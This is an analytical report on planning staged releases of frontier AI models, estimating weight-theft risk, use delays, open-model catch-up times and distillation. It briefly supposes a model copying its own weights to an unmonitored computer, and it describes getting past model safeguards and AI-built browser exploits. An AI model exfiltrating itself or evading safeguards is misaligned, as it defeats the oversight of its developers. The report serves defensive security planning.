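In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5.

Information from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about what developers intend to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, some developers commit to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, which corresponds to SL3. Others have made no public security commitment. In Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in May 2025, the security standard for the company's most capable models covered criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not sophisticated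 insiders or states that target the company specifically.

Outside assessments are even less specific. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers might already be taking the measures that the lower levels require, but they did not inspect any developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

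Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that hackers could get unauthorised access to its models. The company named states, state-sponsored groups and its own insiders as possible sources of the threat, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list almost every imaginable risk in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such access is, but it does show that Anthropic was not assuring investors that it could keep states out.

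These statements don't establish an audited level for any developer. It is reasonable to assume that a leading company is somewhere between SL2 and SL3, and that OC4 and OC5 attackers could get in if they tried hard enough. Anyone with inside knowledge should replace that assumption with what they know about who assessed the protection, when, in which of the five settings, and which attackers the assessor left out. The setting matters because a company's hosted service might meet SL3 while its research systems do not.

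The level of protection is also unlikely to rise much during a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some improvements could come fairly quickly but securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. The GPT-2 and Mythos release schedules each lasted less than nine months. A planner should generally use the protection in place on the day the weights are finished and not count improvements still under way.

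### Leaks and unauthorised use

Outsiders have obtained several models earlier than the developers intended. The starting point for measuring the delay varies across these cases because the developers did not all disclose the same dates.

| Model | What outsiders got | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Weights | 12 days after hosted access began |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | About a week after researchers began to receive it |
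| An early Mistral model, 2024 | Weights, in compressed form | About four months after its main training ended |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the hosted model | The day of the announcement |

Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later the weights were circulating publicly. Meta dated the training to between December 2022 and February 2023, so the weights leaked between a week and about three months after training ended, depending on which model one counts and when Meta finished it. The shorter figure is the useful one for a developer that plans to give copies to outsiders.

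The Mistral case was slower. In January 2024 somebody published a strong language model of unclear origin, and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was one of the company's old models. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer with early access. Mensch said the model's main training had ended on the day Mistral released its first public model, in late September 2023, so the lag was about four months. The time from sharing the weights to losing control of them was shorter, but Mensch did not say when the customer received its copy.

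RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on LLaMA and a Mistral model.

In the Mythos incident, by contrast, no weights are reported to have left Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, members of a private Discord group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They used the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor or as one. They reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and a source said they could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic was investigating, and there was no sign that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's environment.

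Saying the group got in on "the day of the announcement" also makes it sound faster than it was, because Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version for 42 days. The incident is still a warning about vetting, because Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully and the group got in through someone who wasn't a partner.

In three of the four cases, the weights probably leaked through someone to whom the developer had given access: a researcher, a customer's employee or a contractor. For LLaMA this is an inference, because nobody has publicly established who first shared the files. Stable Diffusion is a weaker example, because its weights leaked while the developer was preparing to publish them.

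None of the three weight leaks involved a model that its developer was guarding closely. Meta sent LLaMA to many researchers, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly". People who receive a file on those terms have less reason to be careful with it. We can therefore learn a lot from these cases about the risk of handing out copies, but little about how long a well-defended company could keep its only copies safe. They probably overstate even the risk of handing out copies, because copies that don't leak rarely make the news. OpenAI's partners, for example, studied the larger GPT-2 models for months without any known leak.

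### Why the record does not give a rate

The strongest evidence that theft is rare comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reports no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's count of one or two leaks is consistent with this, because in a leak someone with permission to hold the weights passes them on, which the report evidently does not count as theft. The distinction matters little for a release schedule, because an outsider has the model either way.

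Even if careful attackers had stolen weights, we would expect to see no confirmed thefts. RAND says that publicly known attacks are only a subset of all attacks, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that has stolen a model benefits from staying silent, and the company that lost it may never find out or may prefer not to say. RAND concludes that anyone who relies only on detected attacks will systematically underestimate the most advanced ones.

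Even if every theft came to light, the record would be too short to show that the risk is small. Suppose five developers had each held weights worth stealing for three years, or 180 months in total, without a theft. A theft rate of 1.7% a month per developer would still produce such a record about one time in 20, so the record would not comfortably rule that rate out. At that rate, the chance of a theft during a nine-month schedule is about 14%. A planner with only this record could not tell whether the risk was negligible or that high, and undetected thefts would make the upper figure higher.

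The past may also be a poor guide because states now have more reason to steal models. Few would have mounted a top-priority operation to steal a model from 2022, but a model that finds software flaws better than most human experts, and that its developer is visibly keeping from the public, is a far more attractive target. Security has presumably improved as well, so the rate of theft could have risen or fallen.

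Better data may come from Congress. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their security measures against such theft. Khanna argued that a theft by a hostile group could endanger humanity, and that a theft by China could wipe out the US lead in AI.

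The Reuters reporter Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a machine translation of the story into French, wrote that few cases of hostile actors stealing weights are known. Alper may have written "few" rather than "none" because of leaks, or because of something that happened after December 2025, but names no case. The companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

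Even complete replies would cover only the attempts that the companies noticed. They would still be the best public data so far if they gave the number of attempts against each company, the likely class of attacker, how far each attempt got and how long the company took to notice it. The time taken to notice may be the most useful figure, because a company that typically takes months to notice an intruder can't give much assurance that nobody has broken in during the past few weeks.

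### Writing down a range

Because there is no reliable rate of weight theft, the estimate should be a range for each class of attacker. The early end is the first day a theft is plausible, and the late end is often "no theft during the release schedule". A single date in the middle would hide how much sooner an intelligence agency could steal the weights than a hobbyist.

Here is how that might look for an imaginary developer with the same timing as Mythos, which had 42 days of internal use and then 63 days from the first stage to broad release. An outside assessor has rated all of the developer's systems SL3. In the last column, the developer also gives ten partners their own copies on day 0, which they protect only to SL2. The dates are judgements, and another planner could reasonably choose different ones.

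| Attackers | Developer keeps all copies | Ten partners also hold copies |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | No copy during the schedule | From about day 7, if somebody leaks the weights publicly; possibly never |
| OC3, including insiders | Probably no copy; a well-placed insider could act from day −42 | From day 0; possibly never |
| OC4 | From day −42; possibly never | From day −42, and more likely after day 0 |
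| OC5 | Assume a copy by day 0 if the model is a top priority | The same |

The top row shows why it matters whether partners hold copies. Amateurs could not break into the developer or its partners, but they can download a file that somebody else puts online. The day 7 figure comes from the LLaMA leak and is at the early end of the range, since the Mistral model may have taken much longer to leak.

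For OC4, the range covers the entire period, because SL3 is not guaranteed to stop such attackers and they may have been trying since before training ended. The planner therefore can't rely on any part of the schedule to keep the model from a well-resourced state. For OC5, the table assumes a theft in order to plan for the worst case, since nobody knows whether any state has made stealing a model one of its few top priorities.

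The purpose of the stage determines which end of the range to use. Even a secret theft lets the thief attack software before it is repaired, so a planner should schedule repairs using the early end of the range for every class of thief that might attack that software. For a stage meant for study, only the estimated dates of a public leak matter.

The range needs revising whenever one of its inputs changes, such as when a new partner receives a copy, the weights move to another data centre or an assessor finds a weakness. It also needs revising after a breach in which the weights weren't taken. The Discord group apparently only got to use a model, but such an incident is a good reason for a developer to check whether the same contractor's access could have led to the weights.

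## Estimating how soon others could use or match the model

Stolen weights do no harm until someone gets the model working, and the time this takes is the use delay. Meanwhile, other developers are training their own models, and the time they need to match this one is the catch-up time. A planner has to estimate both, along with the theft lag, because a capability spreads by whichever route is quickest.

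### From a stolen file to a working attack

Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, so this estimate uses Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters as a guide. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. The best AI chips hold just under 300 gigabytes, so a thief needs about ten of them to load the model, or five if the parameters are rounded to half a byte each, plus some spare memory to run it. That many chips fit in one or two servers. Serving millions of customers takes far more hardware, but a thief with a few targets doesn't need it. Intelligence agencies will already have the chips. A criminal group would probably have to rent them, which means putting the stolen file on someone else's computers and paying from an account that investigators may be able to trace.

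The thief also needs software to run the model. Open-weight models usually come with this software, but a stolen file may not. Banerjee's short post *Why Steal Model Weights?* notes that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer built it. A few engineers who know similar models could probably write the missing code in days or weeks. A thief who copied the developer's code along with the weights would save most of that time.

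Safeguards add very little delay, because a thief runs the model without the classifiers and can train away its refusals. Some attackers may not need to retrain the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and that asking a few more times got past the refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of an open-weight model, released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but a thief would be running Claude without most of those safeguards.

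The last part of the use delay is building an attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) measured how long that takes. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to attack each of the six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available on the release date. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It succeeded against all six versions, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attack was a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

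Those run times exclude preparation. The Firefox work cost over $100,000, much of it spent on experiments and on building a realistic offline environment for the model to practise in. But a thief can prepare before the theft using an open-weight model, then switch to the stolen one. A planner should therefore not count preparation towards the use delay of anyone who planned the theft in advance.

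Nobody has published a measured use delay for a stolen frontier model. The ranges below are judgements that a planner could start from.

| Who has the copy | What takes the time | Use delay |
|---|---|---|
| A state agency that planned the theft | Getting the model to run | 1 to 14 days |
| A criminal group or an insider without chips | Renting hardware, finding engineers, preparing attacks | 2 to 8 weeks |
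| People who download a published copy | Waiting for someone to share a version that is easy to run | A few days to a month after publication |

They apply to attacks on software. A harm that also needs laboratory work or special materials would take longer.

### Secret users, sellers and publishers

If the thief uses the copy secretly, nobody else gains the capability. Selling the copy gives the capability to the buyers, and publishing it gives the capability to everyone.

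Secret use of a stolen model suits states best. Banerjee suggests that a state could want a model with its refusals removed, for purposes such as mass surveillance or weapons development, or an unreleased model, to speed up its own AI research. The second motive is strongest early in a staged release, when few others have the model. Both motives give the state a reason to keep the theft secret, because a developer that discovers it will tighten its security and the state may not get a second chance.

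Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, if it copied its weights to an unmonitored computer. For scheduling, this resembles secret use, since the copy would not be available to the public.

Selling stolen weights appeals to people who want money and can't use the model well themselves, such as criminals or an employee with access. Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that the market is good. A stolen model is worth less when open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier. A buyer could not easily recover the money by selling public access, because a company such as OpenAI has more chips and can run models more cheaply. The most likely buyers are therefore governments that want the capability for themselves and lack the skill to steal it. Each sale also gives another party a copy it could leak.

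Publishing stolen weights makes no money, so the usual motive would be ideological, such as a belief that models should be open to all. States have good reasons to avoid it, because publication would expose the theft and cause a diplomatic dispute, and the developer could prove the model was its own, for example if it had trained the model beforehand to respond to a secret phrase. Banerjee thinks activist hackers are very unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

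Banerjee's post is quick reasoning about motives and does not examine actual cases. Given how LLaMA and the Mistral model leaked, a planner should look first at partners' copies to prevent publication, and at the developer's own systems to prevent secret use.

### Whether running costs protect a stolen model

Stealing a model's weights saves the cost of training it but not the cost of running it. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could make weights less worth stealing. He considered a future in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and developers improve results by using 100 times more computing for each answer. Stolen weights would then be worth only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold a year. Anyone using the model on the scale that people use leading models now would pay far more to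 run it than the theft had saved in training.

The running costs of a cyberattack are too low for this to help much. AISI gave each model 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models process, for one attempt at a simulated network attack. Each run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices. A thief with less efficient equipment might pay more, but wouldn't pay the developer's profit margin.

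The Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each in computing after preparation, and a single malicious web page works on every vulnerable visitor. A criminal group with $1 million, the top budget in RAND's third class of attacker, could spend half on the theft and $100,000 on preparation and still afford 400 attacks at that price. Even if the stolen model cost twice as much to run as GLM-5.3, the group could afford 200.

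Ord's assumption about training has not held either. Epoch AI, which ran the Firefox experiment, estimates that xAI used about 24 times as much computing to train Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Epoch AI calls the Grok figure speculative, but even a much smaller increase would break the assumption. Ord also considered the possibility that developers would use the extra computing during training, and found the effects on governance more ambiguous. In that case a thief benefits from the extra computing, because its results are in the weights.

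Running costs matter more to a thief who needs a lot of output. Selling access to the public, reading an entire population's messages or running thousands of copies as researchers would all take many chips. The cost of those chips weakens the market for stolen models and limits how much a poorer state could speed up its research. It does little to prevent attacks that need less output, such as exploiting an unpatched browser.

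### The measured gap between open and closed models

Catch-up time is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can test them and their release dates are known. Researchers take an open-weight model, find the closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average gap at three months.

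Individual scores are uncertain. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April, with a margin of error from 148.4 to 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so an estimate based only on Kimi K2.6 would give a slightly longer gap than the average.

AISI measured the gap for hacking in two ways and published the results in July. The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated attacks on computer networks. The main one has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier.

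AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. Together, the two tests give a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The newest figure, from October, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which reports that GLM-5.3 matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch's separate hacking index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

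| Measured by | What the test covers | Gap | Published (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months | 29 May |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | July |
| AISI | Long simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months | July |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months | 23 September |
| Epoch AI | Hacking index | 6–7 months | 16 October |

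The October figure suggests that four months is near the short end of the range. It does not show that the gap in hacking has widened since July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests.

### Why the practical gap may be longer or shorter

A gap measured in this way is the time others took to match an older model, and matching the newest closed model may take longer. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, scoring 51 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking when Z.ai released it, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

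Large jumps can take longer to match. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models needed more than a year to reach GPT-4's level on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. OpenAI introduced reasoning models with o1-preview in September 2024. The first really capable open-weight equivalent, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later but did not fully catch up. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

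Tests can also understate how far behind a model is. A developer can train for the kinds of problems used in tests, and short tasks don't show whether a model can sustain a long attack. On AISI's main network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11, then stalled. After AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, The Decoder reported that the model was ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models at developing exploits for flaws in Chrome.

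Other evidence suggests that the practical gap is shorter. AISI did not tune its set-up for the best performance from open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Attackers can also make up for a model's lower ability with more attempts. For the price of one $85 run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times.

Attackers may not need to match the best model, only to succeed against their chosen target. GLM-5.3, for example, had not caught up with Mythos Preview by Epoch's measure, because counting back six or seven months from its August release gives January or February, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Yet Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, wrote in September that models with similar abilities had arrived, because GLM-5.3 could build a complete exploit by itself. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when Z.ai's models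 look dangerous, but the Firefox experiment supports the claim about exploits.

The two findings are compatible if the planner defines the capability precisely. "Can exploit a browser flaw without expert help" and "scores as well as Mythos Preview" are different thresholds, and others reached the first one sooner. The planner should choose the threshold based on the purpose of the stage. If the purpose is to repair software, the threshold is the ability to exploit the flaws that defenders have not yet fixed.

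This choice greatly affects a plan. The earlier calculation for open-source repairs used 2 December as the end of the head start. If GLM-5.3 counts as a match, the head start ended in August. With an end date of 31 August and the same 45 days for users to install patches, maintainers would have had 56 days to write 1,282 patches, or about 23 a day, compared with 8.6 a day under the December deadline.

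Another closed developer can catch up even faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, so it did not give every attacker the same ability. But a developer that holds its model back should expect pressure to release it once a competitor sells a similar one, and a planner should record the date of that competing release separately.

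### How distillation shortens the catch-up time

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by using false accounts to get around its ban on access from China. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts (Fortune, 2026).

The next campaign Anthropic reported was larger than those three combined. In a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading members of the US Senate Banking Committee, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. According to the news report on Euronext, the campaign ran between 22 April and 5 June, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation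 campaign yet against Claude* reports that the questions concentrated on software engineering and reasoning over long tasks.

That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days, no more than a busy programmer might make. A developer checking one account at a time could easily miss it, and would have a better chance of catching it by looking for groups of accounts that behave alike.

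In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies and says they have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies reach the models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies conclude that distillation significantly shortens development and lowers its cost.

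The agencies say in their advisory that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was public for three days in June and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 later that month. If the agencies are right, Moonshot needed only a few weeks of public access.

The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weak results at developing exploits. A student model learns from the answers it receives, and Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. Safeguards may therefore slow the copying of the most dangerous skills through hosted access.

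The agencies also recommend stricter identity checks and subtle changes to the answers that suspected copiers receive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) gives examples such as shallower reasoning and a silent switch to a weaker model. If the system mistakes an outside tester for a copier during a study stage, the tester will measure the wrong model without knowing it. Developers that use these methods should exempt testers' accounts and tell the testers they have done so.

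Unlike theft, distillation can't begin until outsiders have access. Unless a vetted partner helped, outsiders couldn't distill the Mythos-class models on a large scale until the public release of Fable 5, 105 days after a thief could first have stolen the weights. The Alibaba campaign ended four days before that release, so it presumably used Anthropic's weaker public models. Keeping the early stages small therefore delays distillation, even if it doesn't prevent theft.

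The measured gaps already include whatever help distillation gave Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which make the leading open-weight models and are among the companies the agencies accuse of it. A planner should therefore not subtract extra time for distillation. For a model that only vetted partners can use, catching up may take somewhat longer than the measured gap.

### The longest useful schedule

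Extending a staged release past the catch-up time has no further benefit, even if nobody steals the weights, because by then anyone can download an equally capable model. GPT-2's staged release continued for at least 68 days after the Brown University students had published their copy.

Measurements from 2026 support a limit of four to seven months from the first outside access for hacking ability. A plan for software repairs should use four months, because attackers can do harm before they match the best model. A plan that depends on keeping a large jump in ability from the public could reasonably use seven. For Mythos Preview, the limits fall on 7 August and 7 November, so the 63 days before Fable 5's release were well within both.

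Access tiers with no end date need the same check. After each major open-weight release, the developer should test whether the new model can do what the tier restricts. If it can, the restriction mainly slows defenders, since attackers can use the new model. Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and Ament and colleagues expected it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of attack.

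## Calculating how much of the planned time survives

Even if a staged release is scheduled to end before rivals catch up, theft of the weights can eliminate most of the planned time. A planner can calculate how much remains from the theft lag, the use delay, the catch-up time and the theft rate. Nobody has measured the theft rate, so every rate below is assumed, and each result holds only if its rate is right.

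### When the dates are known

Time 0 is when the weights first exist. The first stage opens at time a, and broad release comes at a + S. Protected time ends when the capability escapes, which happens once the theft lag and the use delay have both passed or once others catch up, whichever is first. The catch-up gaps measured in 2026 start at a model's release, so a planner has to add a to them.

For the Mythos-class models, a was 42 days and S was 63 days. Suppose a thief took the weights on day 60 and needed 14 days to get them working, while others needed four months from the announcement to catch up. The thief would have the capability working on day 74, which is 32 days into the schedule, so about half of the 63 days would survive. A theft on day 30 would leave two days, and a theft on day 20 would leave none.

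### Replacing the theft date with a theft rate

A planner doesn't know when a theft might happen, but can assume a probability for it. The simplest assumption is a constant theft rate, h, so the weights are in as much danger in their first week as in their tenth month. This first calculation leaves out the use delay and the catch-up time.

At a rate of 0.1 a month, the chance of a theft on any one day is about 0.33%. The chance that the weights are still safe after 30 days is 0.9967^30, or about 90.5%. If we use hours or minutes instead of days, the chance that they are still safe after t months approaches e^(−ht), where h is the monthly rate and e is about 2.718. When h is high, it is noticeably larger than the chance of a theft within a month. For example, a rate of 0.5 gives a 39% chance.

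Each day of the schedule counts as protected only if the weights are still safe on that day. On average, then, a day at time t adds e^(−ht) of a protected day. Adding up all the days from a to a + S gives the formula:

**Expected protected time = e^(−ha) × (1 − e^(−hS)) / h**

The part before the multiplication sign is the chance that the weights are still safe when the first stage opens. The rest is the average protected time if they are.

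For Mythos, counting 30 days to a month, a is 1.4 and S is 2.1. At h = 0.1 the formula gives 0.869 × 1.89 = 1.65 months, or 49 days. At h = 0.5 it gives 0.497 × 1.30 = 0.65 months, or 19 days.

| Assumed theft rate per month | Chance of theft before the first stage | Average protected time | Share of the 63 days | Chance of no theft before broad release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 60 days | 95% | 93% |
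| 0.1 | 13% | 49 days | 78% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 19 days | 31% | 17% |

The lowest rate is close to the 1.7% a month that a record of no known thefts from five developers over three years could not rule out. At 0.1 a month, the same developers would have lost about 18 models. That rate is plausible only if thieves want the new model far more than earlier ones or most thefts go unnoticed. A rate of 0.5 describes a model that a top state has made a priority to steal. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses an illustrative rate of 0.95 a year, or about 0.08 a month, for sophisticated attackers acquiring a substitute by any route, including theft, distillation and independent development.

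Outcomes also vary widely around these averages. At a rate of 0.5, there is a 50% chance that none of the schedule survives and a 17% chance that all of it does. In the remaining cases, about 26 days survive on average. A planner who promised defenders the average of 19 days would break that promise more often than not.

### Adding the use delay and the catch-up time

A thief who needs u months to get the model working (the use delay) must steal it u months earlier to do the same harm, so a − u replaces a in the formula. A use delay of 14 days raises the protected time for Mythos from 19 to 24 days at h = 0.5 and from 49 to 52 days at h = 0.1.

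If the use delay is longer than a, the early part of the schedule is safe from theft. Take a nine-month schedule that begins as soon as the weights exist, so a = 0. At h = 0.5 and with no use delay, it keeps 2.0 months. With a two-month use delay, the first two months are safe and the formula gives 1.9 for the other seven, for a total of 3.9. Two months is about the longest delay estimated earlier for a criminal group. A state that planned the theft would need two weeks at most, so the delay mainly protects against slower attackers.

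The schedule effectively ends when others catch up, so if that happens after four months of a nine-month schedule, S is 4 instead of 9. The schedule then keeps 3.3 months at h = 0.1, down from 5.9, and 1.7 months at h = 0.5, down from 2.0. A well-protected developer loses more time this way, because a poorly protected one has usually lost the later months already.

A planner could also treat rivals catching up as a constant rate and add it to h, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* does. This is convenient but probably overstates the risk in the early weeks. At a rate of 0.25 a month, catching up takes four months on average, but there is a 22% chance that somebody matches the model within the first month. A fixed date fits better when rivals must train a model before they can catch up.

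### Why longer schedules return less

Lengthening a schedule adds time at the end, when the weights are most likely to have been stolen already. The table gives the expected protected time, in months, for schedules that begin as soon as the weights exist.

| Length of schedule | h = 0.02 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 5.7 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 9 months | 8.2 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
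| 12 months | 10.7 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| No end date | 50 | 10 | 2 |

The bottom row gives the ceiling, 1/h, which is the average wait until a theft. No schedule can have a longer expected protected time, however late the broad release. Extending a nine-month schedule by one month adds about 12 protected days at h = 0.1, but only about six hours at h = 0.5. Time before the first stage lowers the ceiling. After 42 days of internal use at h = 0.5, even a schedule with no end date would average 30 protected days.

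These ceilings matter for calculations of the ideal head start that ignore theft. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats a release as a game in which the developer chooses how many weeks defenders have a new model before attackers get it. Defenders race to find, patch and test flaws while attackers race to exploit them. Attackers have only the previous generation of model until the head start ends. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the calculated best head start was 24 weeks (168 days) with two software flaws and 12 weeks with one.

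Those lengths depend on an assumed cost of delay and on the chances of success in each race, which a panel of AI personas estimated from test results. With theft added to the 24-week plan, and the same 42 days of internal use, about 112 days would survive at h = 0.1 and 28 at h = 0.5. The plan is 105 days longer than the 63 days Anthropic actually took, and those extra days would add 62 protected days at the lower rate and 9 at the higher one. Release is delayed by the full 105 days in either case, so allowing for theft shortens the best head start. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proves that if the head start is the only benefit of waiting and waiting has a cost, the best length shrinks towards zero as attackers get faster.

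### The time before the first stage

Internal use exposes the weights to theft without giving outside defenders any time to prepare. For Mythos at h = 0.5, cutting the internal period from 42 days to 21 would add 8 days of protected time, while extending the schedule by 21 days would add 3. At h = 0.1, the cut would add about 4 days and the extension 14.

Under the formula, removing a day before the first stage gains more protected time than adding a day at the end if the chance of a theft during the schedule itself is above one half. For a 63-day schedule, this happens when the theft rate is above about 0.33 a month. Below that rate, adding a day at the end gains more.

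The comparison leaves out what the developer does during internal use. Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview during those 42 days, and the first stage would have been riskier without that work. The calculation shows how much protection is lost to internal testing. A developer can reduce that loss by giving a few outside defenders access while its own tests are still running.

### Splitting attackers into classes

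Using one theft rate for all attackers assumes that a student is as likely to steal the weights as an intelligence agency. Security researchers have long distinguished between attackers by skill. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) uses the attacker's skill and the known flaws in part of a computer system to calculate how long the attacker would need to break into that part.

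A planner can do something similar by giving each class of attacker its own theft rate and its own share of the total harm, which is the share it would cause if every attacker had the model throughout the schedule. The example below assumes a three-month schedule with no internal use. The rate for people who can only download a copy is the rate at which somebody puts one online without either of the other classes having stolen it.

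| Attackers | Assumed theft rate | Share of time that survives | Harm share, spread widely | Harm share, mostly states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top states | 0.5 | 52% | 20% | 80% |
| Criminal groups and insiders | 0.05 | 93% | 30% | 15% |
| People who can only download a copy | 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 5% |
| **Value that survives** | | | **87%** | **60%** |

The bottom row adds up each class's surviving time multiplied by its harm share. When harm is spread widely, the total is 0.518 × 20 + 0.929 × 30 + 0.985 × 50, or 87%, using one more digit for the surviving times than the table shows. States and criminals could also download a copy that somebody else put online, but allowing for this changes neither total after rounding.

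The theft rates are the same in both columns, so the difference between 87% and 60% comes entirely from who would do the harm. These harm shares deserve as much attention as the theft rate, which developers tend to concentrate on because their security teams can influence it. The shares depend on the capability. Finding flaws in banking software might appeal most to criminals, while planning a long campaign against another country's power grid would mainly interest states.

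### When a thief publishes the copy

The calculation so far assumes that each thief keeps the copy secret. If every thief published it immediately, all classes would get the model as soon as any one of them stole it. The theft rates would add up to 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.56, and only 48% of the planned three months would survive for each class. The harm shares would no longer affect the result, because the delay would be the same for every class.

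Publication could therefore do more damage than the theft. Suppose a top state is certain to have a copy from the first day and never shares it. If harm is spread widely, 77% of the value survives, compared with 48% if every thief publishes. But if states would cause 80% of the harm, the same theft leaves only 19%, which is far worse than publication at the assumed rates.

Assuming that every theft ends in publication is also extreme, since states have good reasons to keep a theft quiet. If one in ten thefts by states or criminals ended in publication, about 81% of the value would survive if harm were spread widely, and 58% if it came mostly from states. The first figure falls by six points because people who could never have stolen the model could get the published copy. This raises their effective rate from 0.01 to 0.065 without any change in their ability to steal.

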